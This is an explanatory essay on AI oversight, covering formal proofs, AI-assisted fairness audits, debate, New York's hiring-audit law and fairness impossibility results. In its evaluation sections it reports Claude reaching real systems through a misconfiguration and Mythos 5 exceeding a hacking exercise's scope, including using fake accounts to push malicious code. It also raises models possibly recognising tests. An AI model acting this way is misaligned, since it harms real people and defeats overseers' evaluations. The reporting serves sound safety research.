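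Even with better access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

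### When a program can check the work

People can rely on some AI work without trusting the AI that produced it. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter whether the proof's author was honest or far cleverer than the person relying on it. Even an obfuscated argument fails if any step is invalid.

Anthropic and the company Theorem have applied this to ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, shared code that other programs use. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. The best-known earlier example, the proof of the seL4 operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

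A typical result is a proof that a small test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An ordinary test shows only that the program didn't crash on the few inputs it was run on.

Someone still has to read the theorem's statement, though not its proof. In this example, the theorem covers a test program that does one thing at a time on one family of chips, RISC-V. An engineer whose server handles many requests at once on a different chip needs another theorem. The proof also doesn't show that the program gives the right answers, since a program can return the wrong patient's record without any memory error.

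Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing what to prove and how to describe the software formally. They write for a firm that sells this kind of work, but the point is sound. In their example, an engineer at Anthropic asked Claude to translate one of the company's software tools into formal language, which led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. But a proof about a formal description shows nothing about the tool if the description is wrong, and in this example Claude had written the description too.

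### Why most safety questions lack a checker

A proof checker needs exact rules for how a system behaves and an exact statement of what must never happen. Safety evaluators lack one or both for most of what they want to know.

| Question | What a checker would need | Does anyone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can this program crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size? | The rules of the chip and a definition of a memory error | Yes |
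| Does this program do what its users expect? | A full list of their expectations | Seldom, because developers leave many of them unwritten |
| Would this pathogen protocol work for a novice? | Exact rules for cells, equipment and clumsy people | No |
| Would this model behave equally well outside the test? | A description of every situation it will meet, and of behaving well | No |

Formal proofs can still help with the software around a model, such as the code meant to keep an agent off the internet. But in Anthropic's four incidents, Claude reached real systems because of a misconfiguration. A correct proof that the isolation software had no memory errors might not have prevented them.

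Evaluators can also check some results automatically without a proof, but such a check can miss harmful actions the model took along the way. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data, known as a flag, from a simulated network. A program can check whether the model returned the right flag. But according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one, it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. To recognise that this was wrong, a reader had to know what the exercise was meant to allow.

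The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. Repeating the same exercise wouldn't settle the question, since the models would be expected to behave well in either case. The evaluators would need a test that the models mistake for real use, and a way to confirm that the models had done so.

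## Fairness audits carried out with AI help

Fairness auditors have also begun to use AI models for some of their reading. Most of this work comes from outside scalable oversight research. The projects differ in whether the final judgment of unfairness comes from an auditor, a language model, a crowd or a formula.

### An auditor marks the tests that a model suggests

In an early auditing tool called AdaTest, a language model proposed test cases for another model and a person checked the results. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, built a version called AdaTest++ that gave the person more control. Auditors could ask for particular kinds of test in plain English, see their tests arranged in a tree of topics, and label a result "Not sure" as well as pass or fail.

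The researchers first watched six specialists in algorithmic harm use a prototype. One specialist noticed that a sentiment classifier had labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would misread other sentences that start happily and end badly. The researchers turned strategies like this into ready-made requests for less experienced auditors.

Six practitioners at a technology company then used the tool for half an hour each. Three looked for identity bias in a commercial sentiment classifier, and three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. The language model's suggestions produced 80% of the failures the first group found and 64% of those the second group found. One auditor found that the classifier rated being born into a wealthy family as positive and into a poor family as negative.

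The auditor gave the final verdict on every test, and the researchers had no answer key to check those verdicts against. Nobody did the same audit without the tool. The percentages therefore show how much auditors used the suggestions, but not whether they found more than they would have alone.

The six auditors created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. This is partly because they had two different tasks, but a second auditor would probably still find problems that the first had missed. The "Not sure" label was also useful, because some auditors couldn't decide which sentiment to assign to a sentence about a single mother working to support her children. A model that writes more tests will also write more ambiguous ones, and the auditor still has to decide what to do with them.

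### A model compares replies to different names

A year later, OpenAI had a language model make the judgments as well. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) studied fairness towards the person using a chatbot, rather than towards people whom an employer or lender uses one to assess. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of their chats. The researchers took the first messages of real chats and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They covered six models and 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or recommending a restaurant, with 1.1 million distinct messages.

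GPT-4o then compared the replies in pairs. Its prompt included the user's message and two replies, but not which reply went to which name. It had to judge whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither.

The researchers hid the names because GPT-4o had earlier called almost any difference a harmful stereotype when it knew who had received each reply. It often did so again after they swapped the two groups, which contradicted its first answer.

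Chatbot replies also vary by chance, so a single pair of replies proves little. Suppose a user asks for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women get teaching projects 60% of the time and men 50%, a random pair has a 30% chance of giving the woman teaching and the man engineering, and a 20% chance of the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first to get a net rate of 10%. If both sexes get teaching projects half the time, the two rates are 25% each and the net rate is zero.

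For the newer models, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in randomly chosen chats. The rate was highest for story writing, where a model has the most freedom, and exceeded 2% there for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o's assessment of the replies showed no significant differences in quality between groups.

GPT-4o gave the final verdict on nearly all of this, because the chats were private. To check its verdicts, the researchers took about 50 pairs of replies to public messages for each comparison and had 40 people rate each pair. The raters for each racial comparison were evenly split between the two races.

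| Comparison | Correlation between GPT-4o and the average human rating | Pairs on which both leaned the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 41.8% |

A correlation of 1 means the ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means no relationship. The last column is less reliable because many pairs had ratings so close to zero that their direction was mostly chance. The Hispanic comparison also used only 43 pairs, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.58.

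The choice of AI rater may matter there too, since Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison. The correlations may also overstate agreement in everyday use, because the researchers chose pairs that covered the full range of GPT-4o's ratings. In ordinary chats, nearly all pairs would be rated close to zero, where agreement is harder to achieve.

### One answer for Jun and another for Brady

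The cases where GPT-4o and the human raters disagreed are more informative than the averages. In one, a user had asked what RLHF was (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots). The chatbot explained it correctly when the user's name was Jun, but invented a medical term for passing gas when the name was Brady. GPT-4o rated this pair of responses 1.00, the highest possible, for a harmful stereotype about Asians. The average human rating was −0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the raters mostly saw no harmful stereotype or disagreed about its direction.

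GPT-4o's judgment had some basis, because giving the technical answer to the Asian name fits the stereotype that Asian people are good with technology. A rater who had never heard of RLHF might have taken both answers as honest guesses. But the raters' view also had some basis, because Brady received the false answer and it isn't obvious that a correct answer harmed Jun or Asian people generally. GPT-4o's complete certainty is the hardest part to defend.

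Nobody can say who was right about the harm without first deciding what counts as harm. But the researchers could test how much of the disagreement came from missing knowledge by telling a new group of raters what RLHF means and collecting their ratings. If these ratings were higher, the first group had lacked information. If they stayed near zero, the raters and GPT-4o probably differed about what makes a stereotype harmful.

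Eloundou and colleagues use the average human rating as their target, but they add that GPT-4o may be more accurate than the raters where it has more knowledge. They suggest this may explain a disagreement over two lists of software tools. GPT-4o confidently rated one list as more technical, while people leaned slightly towards the other, perhaps because only experts would recognise the more advanced tools. Both positions are reasonable, but together they make it hard for the model to fail the check, because an auditor can count any disagreement as either the model's mistake or its superior knowledge unless someone examines the individual cases.

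The researchers also used GPT-4o to look for differences that nobody had thought to test. It read seven pairs of replies at a time and suggested patterns, then merged the duplicates and labelled every pair for each pattern. The researchers used a statistical test to remove patterns that chance could explain. For example, GPT-4o judged the reply to a woman's name to be in simpler language 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. No individual user could notice a gap that small. People's ratings of simple language correlated only 0.48 with GPT-4o's. The researchers describe these results as a proof of concept.

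### Five hundred people choose what to review

An AI can produce hundreds of suspected biases, so someone has to decide which to investigate first. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a crowd make that decision in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*.

One audit started from a government survey of how Americans spend their time. For each activity, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. GPT-5.4 then played 20 characters from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, and made each character's choice. If 18 of the 20 women and 10 of the 20 men called the nurse, the gap between the two groups would be 40 percentage points.

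The researchers kept a situation if the gap was statistically significant. Otherwise, they could have the model rewrite it up to three times. Because they were searching for biases, the resulting count of 506 cases doesn't measure how common such biases are. Two researchers also read the situations without knowing which kind of group each one tested, to catch wording that gave it away. When two other models made the choices in 306 of the cases, the groups came out in the same order in 92.8% and 94.1% of them, so most of the gaps are not specific to GPT-5.4.

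Next, 500 people in the United States made 8,010 choices between pairs of these 306 cases, each time picking the one they thought more deserved a review. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed 52.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

The combined choices still produced a ranking with some structure. Thirty-six cases ranked clearly above average and 34 clearly below, compared with about 17 in total when the choices were randomly shuffled. Combining many choices can produce such a ranking even when individuals agree only slightly more often than chance. If every pair has a more popular case and two people agree 52.9% of the time, each person picks the popular one about 62% of the time, and the majority of a 25-person panel would pick it nearly 90% of the time. A larger panel identifies the more popular case more reliably, but that case isn't necessarily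 the more serious one.

People prioritized cases with higher stakes and those in which every character in a group made the same choice. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology. An auditor who sorted cases by gap size, as standard fairness metrics encourage, would therefore review them in a different order than these people would.

Some participants' written explanations also show how an auditor's own stereotypes can enter an audit. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, while another found it realistic and saw no problem. In a different case, male characters called their children's caregivers more often than female ones, and a participant doubted the figures because they believed women are more attentive to children.

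Of the 451 explanations the researchers analysed, 13 defended a gap by appealing to a stereotype, and nine rejected a gap because it contradicted one. These came from only a handful of people, and the researchers chose the participants from an online panel, so the counts can't show how often professional auditors would do the same. But they do show directly that a judge may accept a bias because it looks like common sense, which the experiments on judges' prior beliefs could only suggest. No AI argued against the participants' first impressions, so the study doesn't show whether debate would have helped.

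Gender identity cases got the lowest priority of the three kinds. One case, in which all 20 non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, ranked 276th out of 306. Some participants said they found this choice believable. An office that reviewed only the top of such a ranking would miss the biases its reviewers found most natural, much as Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed the transcripts that nobody had included.

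No one in this study gave a final verdict on whether any case was unfair. Alexander and colleagues recommend using the crowd's ranking to guide further investigation, keeping a record of minority opinions, and including people from the groups concerned.

### Arguments whose strength a formula decides

The judge in a debate can be swayed by rhetoric or prior beliefs. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that reaches a verdict without a judge. The method sets out arguments for and against the presence of bias and calculates the strength of each. It applies to systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as a hiring assistant that recommends or rejects candidates.

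Suppose the assistant has rejected a woman, and an auditor wants to know whether it is biased against women like her. The method has four steps.

1. The auditor finds the applicants most similar to her, called her neighbourhood. Suppose the assistant recommended 60% of the men in it and 40% of the women.
2. The program builds two opposing arguments, that women are disadvantaged in this neighbourhood and that they are advantaged. The men's 60% supports the first argument, and the women's 40% counts against it. Under one of the scoring rules that the researchers tested, the strength of the first argument is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and the strength of the second is zero.
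3. The program raises objections to the neighbourhood itself. It may be too small, it may leave out similar people who would have changed the result, or it may consist almost entirely of one group.
4. The program repeats this for neighbourhoods of different sizes and combines the results into one score for the claim that the assistant is biased. The score starts at zero, so the assistant counts as unbiased until there is evidence against it.

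The scoring rule in the third step subtracts the strength of each argument from one. It multiplies the results for the opposing arguments, does the same for the supporting arguments, and subtracts the second product from the first. A negative result counts as zero. Suppose the neighbourhood has only 25 people and the auditor has set a minimum of 30. The objection then has a strength of 5/30, or about 0.17, and the strength of the argument that women are disadvantaged falls to (0.6 × 0.83) − 0.4, or about 0.1. With 15 people, the objection has a strength of 0.5 and the strength of the argument falls to zero.

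The fourth step uses the same rule. If two neighbourhoods support the claim of bias with strengths of 0.2 and 0.1, and a third opposes it with 0.05, the score is 0.95 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 0.23. Neighbourhoods that agree strengthen one another. But in the experiments, the neighbourhoods were the 50, 100 and 200 people closest to the same person, so the larger groups included the smaller ones. Because some people were counted up to three times, three agreeing neighbourhoods are weaker evidence than three separate samples would be.

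The researchers tested the method on models in which they had planted a bias, so they knew the right answer. One of these models rejected every Black woman. With the three neighbourhoods combined, the method classified every case correctly for all three planted biases. An earlier argument-based method found none of the bias against Black women because it tests one characteristic at a time.

They also trained a simple model on data from COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In a sample of 1,000 people, the new method flagged 77 cases of bias against African-Americans, compared with two for the earlier method. For Hispanic people, the new method flagged 13 cases and the earlier one 26. When GPT-4o made the predictions, the new method flagged 129 cases of bias against African-Americans and the earlier one none. The 77 cases fit earlier research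 on COMPAS. But nobody planted a bias in these models, so a higher count could mean the method is more sensitive or raises more false alarms.

A formula has advantages over a person judging a debate. Debaters can't sway it with flattery or persistence, and two auditors who use the same settings will get the same score. Ayoobi and colleagues point out that debates usually inform someone else's decision, so the recorded arguments may not be the reasons for it. With their method, anyone can trace the score back to the arguments that produced it.

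People still make the important judgments, but they do so when they set up the method, by choosing which groups to protect and what makes two applicants similar. Suppose similarity includes career breaks, and the assistant recommends 20% of all applicants who have had one, men and women alike. The neighbourhood of a woman with a career break would then show no gap between the sexes, so the method would find no bias, even if women have far more career breaks and the assistant is wrong to penalise them. A reviewer who was suspicious of career breaks would also miss this bias, but an opposing debater could at least raise the issue, while the program is limited to the objections its designers gave it.

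The two approaches could work together. Ayoobi and colleagues suggest using the calculated arguments to structure a conversation in which a person questions an AI about its evidence. They leave building this and testing it with users to future work.

### When AI judges debate each other

Another way to remove the human judge is to have AI models argue a question and reach a verdict. An early attempt, *Your Large Language Model is Secretly a Fairness Proponent* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), had a model play people with different backgrounds and debate contested questions, such as whether a man should pay a bride price. Other AI characters then acted as the jury. They judged whether a conclusion covered enough points of view to be acceptable, so their verdict couldn't establish whether a particular system discriminates.

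Combining several AI judges can make their verdicts less reliable. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model scored two answers to the same question, a second model criticised the scores, and the first could then revise them. The researchers repeated the process after a change that shouldn't have affected the verdict, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. The table gives the results for one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which debated either a copy of itself or the larger DeepSeek-V3.

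| Change to the task | Same verdict, no debate | After one round with its own copy | After one round with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 77.2% | 69.6% | 59.4% |
| Making one answer longer but no better | 73.6% | 65.4% | 64.0% |
| Adding that most people prefer one answer | 72.8% | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Asking the judge to reason through the task first | 79.5% | 72.3% | 64.4% |

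The drop came in the first round, and later rounds changed little. By contrast, a model that read several separate judgments before writing its own was less affected than a single judge. Adding one debater with a built-in correction for order also helped.

The biases Ma and colleagues report are not social biases, and the experiment didn't test whether the judges treated women or Black people differently. Part of the drop may not be bias in their sense, because a longer exchange gives a model more chances to change its verdict at random. Counting changed verdicts can't separate these random changes from systematic ones.

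A judging bias can still produce a social bias if the trait it favours is more common in one group. If an AI judge prefers longer texts, and men applying for a job write longer cover letters than women, the judge will favour men without reacting to their sex. Auditors can easily prevent the order effect, where a reply's position affects the judgment. Eloundou and colleagues asked GPT-4o every question twice with the replies in opposite positions and combined the two results. The length effect is harder to prevent, since an auditor can't make all the letters the same length without changing what they say.

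### A missing experiment

None of the studies described here had human judges evaluate an AI debate about a system deliberately made discriminatory. Ayoobi and colleagues came closest, but although they built discrimination into the system, they had no human judge. OpenAI had people rate replies, but there were no known correct answers to check their ratings against.

Fairness questions usually have no known correct answer, but an experimenter could create one by planting discrimination. They could build one hiring assistant that rejects Black women more often than other equally qualified applicants, and a second that doesn't. People without auditing experience would examine one of the two, either unaided, with a single AI advisor, or with two AI debaters, and decide whether it discriminates. Without the second assistant, people who always suspected bias would score perfectly.

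The same experiment could test whether debate corrects an auditor who shares the stereotype, if the experimenter asked participants about their beliefs beforehand. A good result would still apply only to the kinds of discrimination that someone thought to plant. It also wouldn't settle how auditors should treat a real gap whose fairness people dispute.

### Local Law 144 and the audits that nobody saw

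Even competent auditors cannot audit a system without access to it, and their findings may change little if nobody enforces the rules. New York City's experience with Local Law 144 shows both problems. The law requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. It has been in force since July 2023, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers who advise employers.

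The central calculation takes little skill. Auditors report impact ratios, which compare how often the hiring tool selects each group. They don't have to decide who would have been a good worker, although choosing this measure over others is itself a judgment.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little to look for violations itself and reviewed published audits inadequately. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

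The department had found one problem among 32 companies, but state auditors who checked the same companies found 17 possible violations that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. Such a violation may be no more than a missing notice or audit, which takes no special expertise to spot.

The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller's office that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer who hides its hiring software from one who has none. Applicants often don't know that software screened them, so a department that relies on complaints doesn't receive any from them.

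AI help does little to get auditors the records they need. A model could search thousands of company websites for missing notices, but it couldn't tell which of the companies without notices use hiring software. More efficient sampling methods reduce the number of applications that an auditor has to label, but only after the employer has handed them over. Debate between two AIs can't help assess a rejected applicant's file if neither AI has seen it. Someone with legal authority has to demand the records first.

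OpenAI's researchers could replay more than a million private messages because they worked for the company. Privacy prevents anyone else from repeating the audit on the same data. However, the researchers published the hidden instructions through which ChatGPT receives a user's profile, so outsiders can run a similar test on public messages.

The law also covers only some of the decisions that AI now makes. Alexander and colleagues point out that regulation concentrates on specified uses such as employment and education, while many of the gaps they found were in everyday tasks. For example, the model's Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels less often than its White, Black and Asian characters. An assistant that made the same assumption about a real user might phone a clinic instead of booking online, leaving the user with fewer records to rely on in a later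 dispute.

Timko and Schmidt report that the city's department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns its clients to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work. More staff could check more employers under Local Law 144, though they would still need a way to find the ones that disclose nothing.

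## Fairness criteria and acceptable risk as questions with no agreed answer

New York City's hiring law requires auditors to report impact ratios, so lawmakers chose the fairness measure for every auditor. Better access and stricter enforcement would make the reported ratios more accurate, but they couldn't show that lawmakers chose the right measure. Researchers designed scalable oversight to help a judge find the right answer, whereas competent people disagree about what would make a fairness measure the right one.

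### Two groups of 1,000 defendants

Suppose a court uses a test to flag defendants who are likely to commit another crime. Of the 1,000 defendants in group A, 500 would reoffend, and of the 1,000 in group B, 200 would. In both groups, the test flags 80% of the people who would reoffend (its detection rate), and 80% of the people it flags would reoffend (its precision), so a flagged defendant is equally likely to reoffend in either group.

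In group A, the test flags 500 people, including 400 of the 500 reoffenders, so 80% of its flags are correct. The other 100 people flagged are 20% of the 500 who would not have reoffended. In group B, the test flags 200 people, including 160 reoffenders, so 80% of its flags are again correct. The other 40 are only 5% of the 800 who would not have reoffended. People who would not have reoffended are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

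Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula that makes this gap unavoidable. If p is the share of a group that would reoffend, then:

wrong-flag rate = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × detection rate

The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If precision and detection are the same in both groups, group A's wrong-flag rate must be four times group B's. A different test could equalize the wrong-flag rates, but then precision or detection would differ between the groups.

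| What the test equalises | Group | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Detection rate | Wrong-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and detection | A | 400 | 100 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Precision and detection | B | 160 | 40 | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Detection and wrong flags | A | 400 | 50 | 89% | 80% | 10% |
| Detection and wrong flags | B | 160 | 80 | 67% | 80% | 10% |
| Precision and wrong flags | A | 100 | 25 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
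| Precision and wrong flags | B | 160 | 40 | 80% | 80% | 5% |

Of the people flagged by the test that equalises both error rates, a third in group B and a ninth in group A are flagged wrongly. A court that knows this has a reason to give a flag less weight when the defendant is from group B. The test that equalises precision and the false positive rate misses 400 of group A's 500 reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tests that give each person a probability instead of a flag. Their three conditions are that the probabilities are accurate within each group, that reoffenders get the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. The same defendants illustrate the conflict. If the probabilities are accurate, the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders.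 If x is the average score of non-reoffenders and y that of reoffenders, group A gives 500x + 500y = 500, so x = 1 − y, and group B gives 800x + 200y = 200, so x = (1 − y) ÷ 4. Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the test never makes a mistake. The only other exception is when the two groups reoffend at the same rate. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the result applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms, and that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires coming close to one of the two exceptions.

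ProPublica reported that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally precise for both groups. Both sides had their figures right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By Chouldechova's formula, that difference alone would make wrong flags about 1.6 times as common among black defendants who didn't reoffend as among white ones, even with equal precision and detection. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

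Theorists have since extended the impossibility result and looked for ways around it. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends it from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist. It also finds that, when the groups' rates differ, removing all trace of group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything that helps predict the outcome. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), people change their behaviour in response to the test, so the groups' rates can change too. The criteria then become compatible only if the system attaches different rewards or penalties to the same flag depending on the person's group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that, for a model whose probabilities are accurate overall, the weighted violations of the different criteria add up to a set total, and the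 designer decides how to distribute that total.

### What a debate about these figures can settle

Suppose Alice defends the test that equalises precision, and Bob defends the one that equalises both error rates. They agree on every number in the table. In the halving debate, Bob won by pointing to a false count, but here Alice hasn't stated a false count. She argues that a flag should mean the same thing for everyone, and he argues that people who would do nothing wrong should run the same risk of a wrong flag. The judge can't look up either claim, and splitting them into smaller claims doesn't produce any that the judge can look up.

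Debate could still remove some of the disagreement by helping a judge with factual questions. The records count people as reoffenders when the police arrest them again, so a debater might show that the police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct. If the true reoffending rates turned out to be equal, the theorem would no longer force a choice between fairness criteria.

How bad each kind of error is is partly a factual question too. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If a lower threshold would catch 50 more reoffenders and wrongly flag 300 more people, the extra catches would be worth 130 false alarms at a ratio of 2.6, so the change wouldn't be worthwhile. At a ratio of 15 they would be worth 750, and it would be. Debaters can test the evidence behind each estimate, but the ratio also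 depends on how bad it is to lock up someone who would not have reoffended. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* compares the problem to asking a statistician whether a false positive or a false negative is worse.

The purpose of a test may favour one criterion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal rates of wrong flags for decisions to detain people. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs scores that mean the same thing in each group. The book holds that the normative question, unlike the empirical one, has no answer even case by case. Its examples suggest a weaker claim, since they give reasons many people would accept. A debate that brings out such reasons could help a judge, though the judge might still reasonably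 reject them.

With better prediction, the choice of criterion would also affect far fewer people, though it would still have to be made. With 99% precision and 99% detection, the test would wrongly flag 1% of group A's non-reoffenders and 0.25% of group B's, a gap of less than one point instead of fifteen.

### Harm and acceptable risk

Safety evaluators also have to make choices of this kind, starting with what counts as harmful. Couteau and colleagues list safety alongside ethics and cultural appropriateness as areas where people dispute whether a correct label exists. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) report in *Jury Learning* that when an online comment is labelled toxic, over a third of annotators disagree on average, even after allowing for careless labelling. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 against the majority's labels but 0.73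 once the evaluation also accounted for the other annotators. Disagreement this common would defeat the statistical protocols for checking a developer's harm figures.

Even with agreed labels, evaluators have to weigh one kind of error against another. Suppose a developer adds a filter that refuses dangerous biology questions, and 100 out of a million questions come from people who want to make a weapon. A strict setting blocks 99 of the 100 and refuses about 10,000 (1%) of the other questions. A looser setting blocks 90 and refuses about 1,000 (0.1%) of the others. The strict setting therefore refuses about 1,000 more legitimate questions for each additional dangerous one it stops. Two virologists could accept all these figures and still recommend different settings.

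The acceptable level of catastrophic risk is even harder to settle. METR could agree with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low without settling whether it was low enough. Suppose everyone accepts an estimate of 1 in 10,000 per year for a particular model. One evaluator thinks the medical research the model makes possible is worth that risk, while another thinks no company may impose it on people who never agreed to it. New evidence might lower the estimate to 1 in 50,000, but that wouldn't answer the second evaluator's objection, which is mainly about consent.

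The standard for acceptable risk matters less when the estimated risk is very high or very low. Nearly everyone would reject an annual risk of 1 in 10 and accept one of 1 in a billion. Oversight that improves the estimate can therefore sometimes make the disagreement irrelevant, but not when the estimate falls between the thresholds that reasonable people would choose.

### Judges who measure and judges who decide

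Most oversight experiments treat the judge as a measuring instrument, which can be wrong because the correct answer doesn't depend on its reading. If a virologist calls a working protocol harmless, for example, an experiment could show the mistake. An evaluation team can check such a judge against an answer key, correct for a known bias, add more judges or find a better one.

A judge who chooses a fairness criterion or a risk threshold acts as an authority, like a legislature setting a speed limit. The legislature's choice creates the limit, so there is no true limit against which to measure its error or recalibrate it. People can still object that the legislature had no right to decide, ignored those affected or gave no reasons, and the remedy is an appeal or an election.

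Methods for making judgments more accurate can mislead when the judges are choosing a standard rather than applying one. Voting improves accuracy when most judges lean towards the right answer. But if most reviewers prefer equal precision to equal error rates, a larger panel only makes that preference more likely to win the vote.

People can also treat questions of fact as theirs to decide. A reviewer who marks people down for career breaks may call this a personal standard, but the belief behind it, that such people do worse work, is either true or false. An official entitled to choose the fairness criterion can base that choice on a factual error, such as thinking that equal precision guarantees equal wrong-flag rates. A debate could correct both of them and still leave the choice of criterion to the official.

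In the proofs about debate, whatever the human answers counts as correct. That assumption suits questions that an authority settles by choosing, but it rules out errors by a judge who is trying to measure something. Experiments with answer keys have the opposite limitation, since they can score only answers to questions of measurement.

### What people would conclude on reflection

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, propose a standard for correct answers to value questions. The right answer is the one the judge would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and helpful feedback on their own biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell hope that debate can approximate it by showing the judge the most important considerations on each side. The verdict is then an estimate of the judge's own considered opinion,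 and it is wrong if further reflection would overturn it.

Irving and Askell concede that people and cultures will disagree even after unlimited reflection. They say an aligned AI should recognise such a disagreement, then either choose an action that is reasonable on both views or return the question to humans for more deliberation. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. That works fairly well for the release of a dangerous model, which a developer can postpone, but badly for a bail decision, because the defendant must be either held or released in the meantime and both have consequences.

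It is also unclear whether a person has one reflective opinion to measure. Irving and Askell acknowledge that moral judgments come from a messy mixture of mental processes in which reasoning plays a limited part. The same judge might settle on different criteria after hearing the same arguments in a different order. Researchers could test this without knowing the correct answer by showing similar groups of judges different debates on the same question. If the groups' opinions converged, that would be some evidence that debate was bringing out a stable view. If they didn't, the verdict would depend partly on which debate the judges saw.

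Debate may also magnify a prejudice that reflection ought to remove, because a judge who enjoys arguments that confirm a bias will reward debaters who supply them. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, and they want to find or train better judges. They take forecasting as their example, where some amateurs consistently predict world events better than professionals. But researchers can identify good forecasters by checking their predictions against events, and no comparable outcome shows whether a judge has chosen the right fairness criterion.

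As a partial substitute, they suggest repeating an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés under names that sounded either White or African American, and found that the name affected how often employers responded. The new version would add a short debate about each résumé. Researchers wouldn't know whom the employer should call back, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. The test can expose judges who break this rule, but it can't show which judges would choose well between two criteria that each have respectable support.

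### Letting the people affected decide

Another answer is for audits to directly involve the people most likely to be harmed, as *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a study of the algorithmic auditing field, recommends. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), Pranav, Valentine and colleagues tried this at a conference workshop, where 16 queer participants audited four kinds of AI system in small groups. Each group had half an hour to classify the harms and trace them to a stage of development.

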